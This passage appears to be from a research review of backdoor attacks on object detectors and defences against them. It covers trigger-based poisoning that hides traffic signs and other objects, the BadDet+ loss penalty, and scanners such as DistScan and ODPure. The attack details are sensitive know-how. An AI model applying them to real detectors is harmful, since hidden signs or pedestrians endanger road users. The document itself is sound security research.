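Dunnett and colleagues test every object separately. If an image contains seven objects large enough to carry a trigger, they make seven copies, each with the trigger on a different object. The attack succeeds on an object if the detector returns no box of the object's original class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Duplicate detections can't inflate the success rate, because a single correct box means the attack failed. But an object also counts as hidden if it receives the wrong class or a badly misplaced box, so even this measure includes more than disappearances.

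The trigger in these tests is a blue square with sides a tenth as long as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. The tests exclude objects that would need a trigger smaller than 4 pixels. Dunnett and colleagues repeated Luo's attack, which sets the boxes of marked objects to zero size, and Cheng's, which puts triggers in the background and leaves the annotations unchanged. They also tried an obvious fix for each attack. For Luo's, they deleted the boxes instead of zeroing them, and for Cheng's, they varied the size of the background triggers.

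The table gives clean mAP on COCO, followed by the share of marked objects that the attack hid.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 39.2 / – | 37.0 / – | 50.4 / – |
| Luo, zeroed boxes | 37.6 / 28.7% | 20.4 / 44.4% | 41.6 / 97.9% |
| Luo, deleted boxes | 37.3 / 35.1% | 36.6 / 39.7% | 38.0 / 97.4% |
| Cheng, one trigger size | 35.3 / 33.4% | 35.7 / 38.2% | 44.1 / 32.2% |
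| Cheng, random trigger sizes | 35.5 / 55.2% | 35.1 / 61.9% | 38.5 / 79.9% |

Cheng and colleagues reported 77.0% for Faster R-CNN, about twice the rate in this table. Most of the gap comes from trigger size. Cheng and colleagues used the same size in training and testing, and when Dunnett and colleagues did too, the attack hid 61.8% of the objects. Scaling the test trigger to each object lowered the rate to 38.2%. Training with random trigger sizes removed this weakness, and the success rate was then 61.6% for fixed test triggers and 61.9% for scaled ones. An attacker who can change only images can therefore still hide most objects from Faster R-CNN and four out of five from DINO, although DINO's clean mAP falls by 12 points.

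Luo's attack works almost perfectly on DINO whether the attacker zeroes or deletes the boxes. This may be because DINO's one-to-one pairing trains it to produce a single box per object, so a backdoor has to suppress only that box. FCOS and Faster R-CNN learn to propose many overlapping boxes and use NMS to choose among them, so they still detect the object if even one good box remains. Dunnett and colleagues use a similar argument to explain differences between detectors in misclassification attacks.

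They also suggest why hiding an object is generally harder than changing its class. Deleting a box makes the object part of the background, and a detector trains on so many background predictions that the few for marked objects contribute little to the total gradient.

### Random positions and real signs

COCO images are crowded, so Dunnett and colleagues always centered the trigger on the object in that dataset. They tested other positions on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), after removing every image with a sign in the "other" category. About 2,500 training images seem to have remained, since they say that 50 images are about 2% of the data. For physical triggers, they used the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which Doan and colleagues had introduced.

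They trained some detectors with triggers at fixed positions (high on the sign, low on it, or both) and others with triggers at random positions. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of signs hidden from detectors trained with fixed positions, then the percentage for those trained with random positions. In the digital tests, triggers are placed the same way as in training. The tests on real signs use PTSD, which has only the three fixed positions, so both groups of detectors are tested on those.

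| Detector and test | Luo, zeroed boxes | Luo, deleted boxes | MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, digital | 61.9 / 32.8 | 59.0 / 27.5 | 13.2 / 7.4 |
| FCOS, real signs | 15.4 / 13.3 | 14.5 / 14.7 | 15.2 / 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, digital | 4.0 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 3.9 | 12.9 / 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, real signs | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 7.7 / 2.6 |
| DINO, digital | 28.0 / 8.1 | 94.4 / 87.2 | 64.3 / 57.4 |
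| DINO, real signs | 27.1 / 4.6 | 70.3 / 71.7 | 54.9 / 53.8 |
| YOLOv5, digital | 65.3 / 22.6 | 65.1 / 17.3 | 54.4 / 49.5 |
| YOLOv5, real signs | 38.1 / 20.9 | 35.5 / 20.1 | 50.7 / 46.0 |

Random placement cuts the success of Luo's attack in digital tests by about half on FCOS and by about two thirds on YOLOv5. The detectors had also trained on random positions, so unfamiliar positions alone don't explain the drop. The comparison slightly favours fixed positions, because the "both" setting uses two triggers.

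The results on real signs support Doan's warning about digital triggers. With fixed positions, Luo's original attack falls from 61.9% with digital triggers to 15.4% on real signs for FCOS, and from 65.3% to 38.1% for YOLOv5. MORPHING loses much less on real signs and gains slightly on FCOS, as expected from training with photographs of real triggers. But it hides fewer than one sign in six from FCOS and Faster R-CNN, whereas Doan and colleagues describe the attack as "remarkably successful". Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to hide signs of any class, which may explain some of the difference.

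The most surprising result is that deleting boxes works well against DINO. The attack needs only poisoned data, yet it hides 87.2% of the signs with digital triggers at random positions and 71.7% of those with physical triggers. Clean mAP is 56.0, compared with 59.3 without a backdoor. Zeroing the boxes instead makes the attack fail, perhaps because DINO has to match every annotated box to a prediction, even a box with no area, and so learns to keep detecting the sign. It is unclear why zeroed boxes worked so well on COCO.

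### More poison

Dunnett and colleagues tested whether weak attacks need more poisoned data, using poisoning rates of up to 100% on the traffic signs. Marking more objects made both versions of Luo's attack hide more signs, but it also lowered clean accuracy, often severely. FCOS's success rate rose at higher poisoning rates but never came close to that of BadDet+, the attack Dunnett and colleagues propose. For MORPHING, the poisoning rate made almost no difference.

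They conclude that an attacker can't reliably make objects disappear through poisoned data alone. Their results support this for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but not for DINO, where deleting boxes was enough on both COCO and MTSD.

### A penalty for recognising the marked object

BadDet+ is a training-control attack. It adds a penalty to the detector's loss whenever a candidate box lies on a marked object and has a high score for that object's true class. For each such box, the penalty is

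−log[1 − σ(z − τ)], where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here z is the logit for the true class (the raw score before conversion to a probability), and τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. The attacker sums the penalties for all boxes whose IoU with the marked object exceeds a second threshold, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

With τ = 0, the penalty is 3.05 for a logit of 3 (a probability of 0.95), 0.69 for a logit of 0, and 0.05 for a logit of −3. Its slope is σ(z − τ), so training strongly lowers the scores of confident boxes and has little effect on those it has already suppressed. Dunnett and colleagues call this a log-barrier penalty, but a true log barrier becomes infinite at a fixed boundary. This penalty is 0.69 at the threshold and rises almost linearly above it, so it discourages high scores without making them impossible.

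Faster R-CNN's class probabilities sum to 1, so for this detector the penalty uses the log-odds of the true class against all the others. With a threshold of 0, the penalty becomes −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Sponge's classification term uses the same expression, but here the sign is correct because the attacker wants p to fall.

Luo's attack is weaker because deleting a box adds only a few background examples to the thousands the network already sees. BadDet+ avoids this problem with a penalty that directly lowers the true-class scores of the boxes that would reveal the object. The ordinary loss then trains the detector to treat the object as background. To change the object's class instead, the attacker keeps the penalty and relabels the object.

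Dunnett and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the penalty creates a backdoor without affecting clean images. Suppose the last layer computes the logit as z = w · h, where h describes the image region and w is the layer's weight vector for the true class. The penalty's gradient with respect to w is λσ(z − τ)h, so training moves w in the opposite direction. This changes the logit at a rate of

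−λσ(z − τ)‖h‖²,

which is always negative if h isn't zero. The effect on clean objects depends on how much their features overlap with those of the trigger. The proof assumes that the two are uncorrelated, and from this it follows that clean predictions stay the same to a first approximation. That is close to assuming the stealth it sets out to prove. In practice, DINO's clean mAP on COCO falls from 50.4 to 44.4.

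The extra computation takes the attacker little time. It adds 12 minutes to each pass through COCO on an H100 GPU for YOLOv5, and two minutes or less for the other three detectors.

### Strong on a screen, weaker on the road

Dunnett and colleagues report the following percentages of marked objects hidden by BadDet+:

| Test | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, trigger in the centre | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 | – |
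| MTSD, fixed positions | 93.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 93.0 |
| MTSD, random positions | 83.7 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| Real signs, trained with fixed positions | 59.6 | 62.0 | 85.2 | 65.6 |
| Real signs, trained with random positions | 62.3 | 63.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |

Random placement weakens BadDet+ by 5 to 10 points, much less than it weakens Luo's attack on FCOS and YOLOv5. The results don't depend on the trigger being blue either. Dunnett and colleagues tested other colours at random positions, and FCOS and DINO missed more signs with a green, red, yellow or multicoloured square than with the blue one.

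Moving to real signs causes a much larger drop. With fixed positions, the average over the four detectors falls from 95% to 68%. Training with random positions gives the same average on real signs, so varying the placement doesn't improve it. BadDet+ still trains on digital squares, and a real sticker differs from them in lighting, angle and sharpness as well as position.

An unfamiliar set of signs could also inflate these rates, because even a detector without a backdoor will miss some of them. The failed attacks give a rough baseline for these ordinary misses. Faster R-CNN missed only about 0.5% of the real signs under Luo's attack, so the 62.0% under BadDet+ must come almost entirely from the backdoor. No attack on YOLOv5 failed so completely, so ordinary misses could account for a larger share of its rates.

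Whether 60% to 85% is enough depends on how the vehicle uses the boxes. An attack may need 98% to change a tracker's output, and only one result here exceeds that, a digital attack on Faster R-CNN with COCO. If the detector finds a real sign in a third of the frames, a tracker could often fill the gaps, unless the detector misses the sign for many frames in a row. Dunnett and colleagues did not test a tracker.

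### How far to trust the repeated tests

Dunnett and colleagues propose a rival attack, so they have an interest in the older ones doing badly. In a later paper on defences, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues repeat the verdict, writing that the older disappearance attacks fail even at extreme poisoning rates. This isn't independent confirmation, and it overlooks their own results for DINO. They have promised to release their code once a venue accepts *BadDet+*, which would make it easier for another group to check the numbers.

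The comparison is also unequal, because BadDet+ requires control over training and the older attacks don't. It shows that an attacker with more access can do better, but not that the older methods are poor for their level of access. The extra access gains little on DINO. With random positions, BadDet+ hides 76.8% of the real signs and deleting boxes hides 71.7%, while clean mAP is 54.3 for BadDet+ and 56.0 for deleting boxes.

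Part of BadDet+'s advantage in clean accuracy may also come from additional training. For the traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues first trained a clean detector on MTSD and then fine-tuned it with the backdoor. They describe the clean training only for BadDet+, so the older attacks may have started directly from COCO weights.

The 50% poisoning rate for BadDet+ is a share of images, while Luo's 5% is a share of objects. Dunnett and colleagues mark one object in half of the images, which on COCO is about 59,000 objects, or 7% of the total. The BadDet+ appendix on poisoning rates gives Luo's original setting as 25%, although Luo's paper states 5%. If the repeated tests used 25%, Luo's attack ran at five times its original poisoning rate. That should have made it stronger, so the mistake can't explain why it hid so few objects.

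Luo and colleagues reported a clean mAP of 36.9 for their poisoned Faster R-CNN, but in the repeated test it is 20.4, too low for any customer to accept. The appendices give no cause. More poison could reduce clean accuracy, but it is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the version with deleted boxes has a clean mAP of 36.6. The zeroed boxes are more likely to be responsible.

A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is how Faster R-CNN's first stage labels anchors. For every annotated box, it labels the anchor with the highest IoU as an object, even if that IoU is low. A box with almost no area therefore still gives the network an "object" to learn. If the area is exactly zero, all anchors tie at an IoU of 0, and code without a safeguard may label them all as objects. FCOS counts a location as part of an object only if it lies inside a box, so a zeroed box should not harm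 it, and its clean mAP is indeed about the same with zeroed and deleted boxes.

If Luo's software silently dropped zeroed boxes, as MMDetection does, the version with deleted boxes is the more faithful copy of the original attack. That version hides 39.7% of objects from Faster R-CNN, even fewer than the version with the damaged detector. The strange clean mAP is a good reason to distrust one number in the table, but correcting that number would not make the attack effective.

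The confidence threshold is a more serious uncertainty, because the definition of success specifies the class and the IoU but not how confident a box must be to count as a detection. If the test accepted a box with a confidence of 0.06, a marked pedestrian would count as detected even though a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 would miss him. Chan and colleagues counted such boxes as vanished. A permissive threshold would help to explain how FCOS could detect 71% of the marked objects with a mAP of only 4.9, since correct boxes with very low confidence would rank below many false ones. It would also fit the result of exactly 0.0% for Faster R-CNN on MTSD, since at least a few marked signs would normally go undetected. The older attacks may therefore be more dangerous in use than the repeated tests suggest.

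### A success rate of 100% with nothing lost

A confidence threshold can also make an attack look too strong. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) studied detectors that look for whatever classes the user names in a text prompt. Their attacker adapts such a detector to a customer's data by training a small set of additional inputs, called learnable prompts, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. One attack they tested for comparison trains only the learnable prompts on the text side.

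On a dataset of vehicles, this simpler attack had a perfect success rate at making the target class disappear, yet the average precision for that class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. On a dataset of mushrooms, the success rate was again perfect, but the trigger raised the average precision from 61.73 to 78.93. Raj and Arora explain that a model can reach a perfect success rate by suppressing the class whether or not the trigger is present.

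The detector can always suppress a class and still have an average precision of 78.57, as good as before the attack, probably because only the test for suppression uses a confidence threshold. Raj and Arora count an object as vanished if no box on it has a confidence above 0.5, while average precision uses confidence only to rank the boxes. If the new prompts lower the confidence of every correct box from 0.8 to 0.4 and keep the order the same, every object counts as vanished and the average precision doesn't change.

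Cheng and colleagues avoid this error by counting only objects that the poisoned detector finds without the trigger. Raj and Arora instead require that the trigger cut the target class's average precision by at least half, and that its average precision on clean images be higher than before the adaptation. The text-only attack fails this test on all six datasets. Their own attack passes on five but fails on a set of aerial drone images, where its success rate is 90% but the average precision falls only from 39.80 to 35.15.

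Dunnett and colleagues don't say whether they excluded objects that the detector misses anyway, but their mAP figures rule out constant suppression as the explanation for BadDet+'s results. On COCO, the attacked Faster R-CNN has a mAP of 36.1 on clean images and 0.07 when the objects carry the trigger. The same comparison rules out constant suppression for Luo's attack on DINO, where mAP falls from 41.6 to 0.2.

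## 2023 to 2026: finding and removing these backdoors

A customer who receives a detector with a backdoor can scan the model before using it, try to repair it, or check each image for a trigger at run time. Researchers have published methods for all three, mostly to counter targeted attacks. They have tested these methods much less often on triggers that hide objects of any class or spoil detection across a whole scene.

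### Reconstructing a trigger

Some scanners try to recover the trigger from the model, a technique called trigger inversion. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from image classifiers to object detectors. The scanner needs the model's weights and a few clean images, ten per class in *Django*. It blends an adjustable patch into each image, using the formula that Chan and colleagues used for their trigger. Gradient descent changes the patch's shape, opacity and pattern until the detector assigns objects of a suspected victim class to a suspected target class, while a penalty keeps the patch small. For a disappearance attack, the target class is the background. If a very small patch succeeds, the model probably has a backdoor.

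A backdoor scanner examines one prediction per image in a classifier, but thousands of candidate boxes in a detector. In one backdoored detector, Shen and colleagues found 84 boxes around the victim object, and the real trigger changed only ten of them. Another, whose trigger hides objects, already classified 85% of the boxes around the object as background without the trigger.

Averaging the loss over all these boxes misleads the search. If 85 of 100 boxes have a background probability of 0.99 and the other 15 have 0.5, the average loss (−log of the background probability) is only 0.11. The optimiser can reduce it little further, even though those 15 boxes may still detect the object. In one of the paper's examples, the loss fell to 0.1 or less, but no object disappeared.

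Django therefore gives each box k its own weight:

loss_k = −IoU_k × φ(p_k^γ; µ, σ) × log p_k.

Here p_k is the box's probability for the target class, IoU_k is its overlap with the true object, γ is an exponent, and φ is a Gaussian curve with centre µ and width σ. The search starts with µ = 0.1 and σ = 2, which makes the curve almost flat between 0 and 1. As σ shrinks and µ rises, the weight shifts to boxes that are close to changing class and away from those that have already changed.

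The attacker's choice of victim and target classes is unknown during scanning, and COCO's 80 classes form 6,320 ordered pairs. Django uses clean images to narrow these down. It keeps a pair if the target class often appears among the top five predictions for boxes on objects of the victim class. This leaves about 93 pairs.

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs competitions in finding backdoors. They report an average AUROC of 0.913. AUROC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The triggers in these models change or hide objects of one victim class, and they report no tests on untargeted or scene-level attacks.

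Shen and colleagues also tested Django against an attacker who trains the model to give the target class a low confidence. Django still found the backdoor at a confidence of 0.6 but failed at 0.51. The low confidence also weakens the attack, which would succeed on only 57% of objects in a system that ignores boxes below 0.6.

### What ODSCAN's search assumes

Much of the same team published a second scanner in 2024. (Its first author is not the Cheng of the clean-label attack.) The method of Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, works as follows:

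1. Paste random patches on or near objects of each class and record which other classes gain the highest scores. Keep the top five victim-target pairs.
2. For each pair, optimise a patch near the victim objects. Start with all the relevant boxes, then give more weight to those with a higher confidence in the target class.
3. Restrict the patch to a polygon inside a small square, usually 5% to 10% of the image's width.
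4. Report a backdoor if the patch succeeds on at least 60% of the images with a target confidence of at least 0.8.

The last step includes the confidence condition because some patches can fool a clean detector on more than half of the images. A scan takes about seven minutes on average, compared with about 50 hours for three older methods that try every pair of classes. ODSCAN was right on 94.7% of TrojAI's models and found 44 of the 47 backdoors that hide objects of a chosen class.

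ODSCAN searches for triggers near the victim object because a distant trigger rarely has a consistent effect on it. Wang and colleagues give this assumption as one reason why ODSCAN fails against scene-level attacks, whose triggers work anywhere. But Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out that such a trigger also works next to the object, so searching nearby should not by itself cause ODSCAN to miss it.

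The lack of a specific class change is a bigger obstacle. Sponge turns background into boxes of many classes, and Blinding suppresses objects of every class while spreading out their class probabilities. The scanner's first step may therefore find no victim-target pair that stands out, and optimising a patch to turn buses into dogs, for example, would search for an effect that the attacker never trained. Luo's attack should be easier to find because it turns every marked object into background, whatever its class, so the scanner could pair any class with background. ODSCAN's published tests do not include this attack.

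When Wang and colleagues tested ODSCAN on Sponge, Blinding and Chan's global misclassification attack, it classified every model as clean. Half the models were backdoored, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet Cheng, Shen and colleagues had reported 95% to 100% accuracy on global misclassification, which affects the whole scene but has a target class.

The ODSCAN team used synthetic traffic-sign images and Chan's original attack settings, while Wang and colleagues used COCO and VOC photographs and varied the trigger's pattern, size and position. Wang and colleagues also attribute the scanner's failure to a restriction to solid-coloured patches, but the ODSCAN paper shows it recovering a hollow circle and a traffic sign when given the correct target class. In Wang and colleagues' tests the scanner never raised an alarm, even on an attack it had once detected almost perfectly, so it may have been set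 up badly for these models. The result is weak evidence that trigger inversion cannot find scene-level backdoors.

### Comparing the two stages of a detector

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Xianda Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024) proposes module inconsistency analysis, which looks for backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. The method compares the output of Faster R-CNN's region proposal network with that of the second stage, which classifies the proposals. The two stages disagree if the first gives a region a high object score and the second labels it background. A backdoor often sits mainly in one stage, so the method flags a model if the average disagreement over its proposals exceeds a threshold.

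Xianda Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on Faster R-CNN and three related two-stage models. YOLOv5 and other one-stage detectors have no separate proposal network, so the method's comparison cannot be made on them. The attack Zhang and colleagues describe is essentially the same as Luo's, including the zeroed boxes. This makes the method one of the few defences designed around an object-level attack without a fixed class, but the paper does not aim to cover scene-level attacks.

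### DistScan: counting classes on clean images

Wang and colleagues designed DistScan, published in August 2026, for scene-level attacks. They start from the observation that a clean detector's candidate boxes roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data. A backdoor disturbs these proportions even when no trigger is present, so the scanner doesn't have to find the trigger. It proceeds as follows:

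1. Collect a small set of clean images. For YOLOv5, use whole images. For Faster R-CNN, cut out single objects, ten per class, and resize them to a common size, because the second stage learns from regions and not from whole scenes.
2. Run the detector and collect its candidate boxes before NMS. Drop those with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the remaining boxes in each class and divide by the total. This gives a share p_c for each class c.
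4. Calculate the share r_c of each class among the annotated objects in the training data.
5. Measure the difference between the two sets of shares by their Jensen-Shannon divergence, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold τ.

With m_c = (p_c + r_c) / 2, the divergence is

JS = ½ Σ_c p_c log₂(p_c / m_c) + ½ Σ_c r_c log₂(r_c / m_c).

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two distributions have no class in common. Unlike some other measures, it stays finite when a class has a share of zero.

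In this example, a detector with three classes is trained on 600 persons, 300 cars and 100 dogs. The table shows invented shares for a clean model and for one with a backdoor.

| | Person | Car | Dog | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Clean model | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| Backdoored model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.106 |

For the backdoored model, the averages m_c are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The first sum in the formula is

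0.30 log₂(0.30/0.45) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.30) + 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.096,

and the second, calculated the same way from the training shares, is 0.117. Half of each adds up to 0.106. With a threshold of 0.05, DistScan would flag this model and pass the clean one. Cars contribute nothing because their share hasn't changed.

The shifts that Wang and colleagues observed match what each attack is designed to do. On clean images, global misclassification makes its target class more frequent, while Chan's disappearance attack makes its target class less frequent. Sponge and Blinding shift many classes at once. These shifts probably occur because the same network weights process images with and without the trigger, so training that changes the class scores on triggered images also changes them slightly on clean ones.

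### Results by attack

The main test covers 288 models, 216 with a backdoor and 72 without. Each combination of attack, dataset and detector has 18 backdoored models, which Wang and colleagues compare with 18 clean models for the same dataset and detector. The table gives the percentage of models classified correctly. ODSCAN scored 50.0% in every row for both detectors.

| Attack | Dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency, Faster R-CNN |
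|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | VOC | 100.0 | 97.2 | 50.0 |
| Sponge | COCO | 100.0 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Blinding | VOC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Blinding | COCO | 97.2 | 94.4 | 77.8 |
| Global misclassification | VOC | 100.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Global misclassification | COCO | 91.7 | 100.0 | 58.3 |

DistScan's accuracy averages 96.99%, and Wang and colleagues report that it beats the best applicable baseline by 27.32 percentage points. That figure matches the gap on Faster R-CNN alone, where DistScan averages 95.83% and module inconsistency analysis averages 68.52%. On YOLOv5, where ODSCAN is the only applicable baseline, the gap is 48 points.

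DistScan's accuracy averages 97.2% on Sponge, 97.9% on Blinding and 95.8% on global misclassification. These differences are too small to rank the attacks, since a single model changes the accuracy in one cell by 2.8 points. In the worst cells, DistScan missed three of the 18 backdoors.

Module inconsistency analysis scored only 50% on Sponge, although its inconsistency scores separated the Sponge models from the clean ones perfectly. The AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets, so every Sponge model had a lower score than every clean model, whereas the method flags high scores. This makes sense if Sponge raises the object scores in the first stage and the class scores in the second, so that the stages agree more than usual. A scanner that also flagged unusually low scores would have found all these models, although it might have raised more false alarms elsewhere.

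Wang and colleagues also tested 360 more models in 18 further settings on VOC, using Chan's other three attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan did less well in these settings than in the twelve settings of the main test, where its mean AUROC was 0.97.

### What the 96.99% depends on

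The accuracy figures come from thresholds that Wang and colleagues tuned on the same models they used for testing. They tuned thresholds for the rival methods the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a customer who doesn't know which models are clean cannot tune a threshold like this.

They also seem to have tuned the threshold separately for each attack. The 18 clean YOLOv5 models for COCO produced one false alarm in the Blinding test and none in the other two. If all three tests used the same clean models, a single threshold would have produced the same number of false alarms in each. A customer wouldn't know which attack to tune for. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so its range of 0.91 to 1.00 in the main test is better evidence that the signal is real. Wang and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold from clean models alone, but this requires having trustworthy models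 to compare against.

Eighteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even a scanner that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 18. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, that scanner would raise about 15 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

Accuracy on Faster R-CNN depends heavily on the choice of images and confidence filter. Without a filter, accuracy is 50% because the detector produces the same number of candidates for every class. A filter of 0.0005 raises it to 95.4% on COCO, but doubling the filter to 0.001 cuts it to 67.6%. Replacing the cropped objects with random whole images reduces accuracy to 68.5%. YOLOv5 is much less sensitive to the filter. Wang and colleagues chose these settings using the same models that appear in the main results, so accuracy on a new dataset or version of Faster R-CNN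 could be considerably lower.

All the backdoors in the main test are also very strong, because Wang and colleagues discarded the weaker ones. A weaker backdoor, such as any of the original Blinding models, may disturb the class shares less. A backdoor that only reduces the AP50 to 20% could still make a detector useless in traffic and might be harder to detect.

DistScan needs the class counts of the training data. These are public for COCO, and TrojAI provides them with its models, but a buyer of a model trained on private data has to ask the seller. If the seller is the attacker, they can report counts that match the model's predictions. DistScan also needs the candidate boxes before NMS, so it can't scan a model through an online service that returns only final detections.

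An attacker who controls training could hide the signal in the model by measuring the class shares on clean images during training and adding a penalty whenever they drift from the true frequencies. The main experiments do not test such an attacker, so it is unclear how much this would weaken the backdoor.

Luo's attack might escape without any such effort. It removes boxes from randomly chosen objects, so each class loses about the same fraction. In the three-class example, removing 5% of the boxes leaves 570 persons, 285 cars and 95 dogs, so the shares stay at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Nothing obvious in the poisoned annotations would bias the detector towards one class. Training could still distort the shares indirectly. Wang and colleagues report no tests on Luo's attack, only on Chan's disappearance attack, which removes boxes from a chosen class.

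### Repairing the model

A customer who finds a backdoor but wants to keep the model can fine-tune it on clean images or prune it. Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, since the backdoor may depend on them. Luo and colleagues tried both methods on their own attack, and the poisoned mAP stayed below 15. A Faster R-CNN without a backdoor scored 35.2 on the same kind of patched images, so neither method came close to restoring normal detection. In similar tests on Detector Collapse, the poisoned mAP stayed below 13.

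Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor in place because the images don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalize the network's response to it. In Chan's fine-tuning test, the disappearance trigger often still worked, but the misclassification triggers mostly didn't.

The amount of clean data matters too. Dunnett and colleagues tried to repair models backdoored with BadDet+ using 50 and 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of their traffic-sign data. A customer who has only downloaded a model might realistically have that few, but a company with thousands of trusted images could retrain more thoroughly. Researchers presenting an attack also ran all these tests, and they have little reason to find the best settings for the defence.

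Xianda Zhang and colleagues propose a more selective repair for two-stage detectors. The defender finds the stage with the strongest inconsistency, reinitializes its weights and fine-tunes the whole model on a small clean dataset. Reinitializing erases whatever the stage learned about the trigger, which fine-tuning alone may leave in place. They report a removal rate 90% better than with fine-tuning alone and a loss of less than 4% in accuracy on clean data.

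This repair assumes that one stage contains most of the backdoor, but blinding alters both stages of Faster R-CNN. Resetting only one could leave the attack intact in the other, and their shared backbone might also respond to the trigger.

### Checking images at run time

Run-time methods look for triggers in incoming images and leave the backdoor in the model. Chan and colleagues proposed one, Detector Cleanse, alongside their four attacks. It blends features of clean objects into each detected box and measures the entropy of the class predictions. Blending makes an ordinary object harder to classify, but a trigger can keep the prediction unchanged. Detector Cleanse flags the image if the average entropy falls outside the normal range.

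Chan's attacks all have a target class, so results on them don't show how Detector Cleanse performs on untargeted attacks. One of them, global misclassification, affects the whole scene, but it still has a target class. Disappearance attacks are difficult for any check that starts from detected boxes, because a vanished object has no box. Even so, a later comparison of defences lists Detector Cleanse as covering disappearance, misclassification and false objects.

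*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (CVPR 2025), which shares several authors with Detector Collapse, introduced TRACE, a method that needs only the detector's outputs. TRACE changes the background and the foreground of each image and measures how much the confidences of the detected objects vary. Compared with clean images, images containing a trigger tend to give more stable detections when the background changes and less stable ones when the foreground changes. TRACE uses both differences to decide whether an image contains a trigger.

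Sponge and Blinding would be demanding tests for TRACE, because Sponge gives it a very large number of boxes to compare and Blinding may leave it with almost none. Wang and colleagues did not include TRACE in their comparison, so their results do not show how it performs against scene-level attacks.

Event Burst Trigger, the latency backdoor for event cameras, was tested against STRIP, an older method based on the same principle as Detector Cleanse. STRIP caught at most 2.7% of the triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It looks for a class prediction that stays stable when an input is blended with others. Event Burst Trigger has no target class, and NMS removes most of the surplus boxes it produces, so the final predictions contain little for STRIP to detect. The Event Burst Trigger paper recommends counting candidate boxes and timing NMS, which suits this attack better.

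Flagging an image doesn't identify the objects on the road. If the vehicle's system discards every triggered image, an attacker who keeps the trigger in view still deprives it of detections. The alarm does at least allow the system to treat an empty list of detections as unreliable.

### ODPure: cleaning the image

The method of Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, published in September, tries to recover usable detections from a triggered image. It repairs the image and leaves the model alone:

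1. Make 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model trained to repair damaged photographs.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies.
4. Group boxes of the same class that lie close together, and discard boxes that have too few neighbours. The standard setting requires about ten.
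5. Return the most confident box from each group.

The damage should break up the trigger, and the restoration should bring back the real objects but not the trigger. The grouping then makes it easier to recover a hidden object than to remove a false box, because a hidden object may need to reappear in only about ten of the 45 copies, while a false box has to disappear from most of them.

Zeng and colleagues tested only targeted attacks. The attack in the disappearance tests hides people. The table shows the percentage success rate before and after cleaning for three triggers. The chessboard is 29 pixels wide, and the other two are 15 pixels wide.

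| Dataset and detector | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 96.5 → 20.8 | 98.5 → 35.1 | 71.1 → 44.0 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 69.3 → 18.9 | 57.7 → 17.8 | 49.9 → 24.4 |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |

ODPure is least effective against the white patch, which has no fine texture for the damage to destroy. Zeng and colleagues write that it still reduces this trigger's success by over 60%, but the largest reduction in their results for a white patch is 56%. The remaining success rate ranges from 24% to 73% across the three types of attack. Luo's main trigger is also a white patch, so ODPure could work poorly against the best-known untargeted attack.

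Detector Collapse's Sponge attack could slow down ODPure as well as the detector, because each of the 45 copies in which the trigger survives could yield hundreds of boxes. ODPure calculates the distance between every pair of boxes in a class. At 300 boxes per copy, it would have to group up to 13,500, which would mean about 91 million distances if they were all in the same class. Blinding might be easier to counter, provided that damaging the copies breaks the trigger in enough of them for the real objects to reappear.

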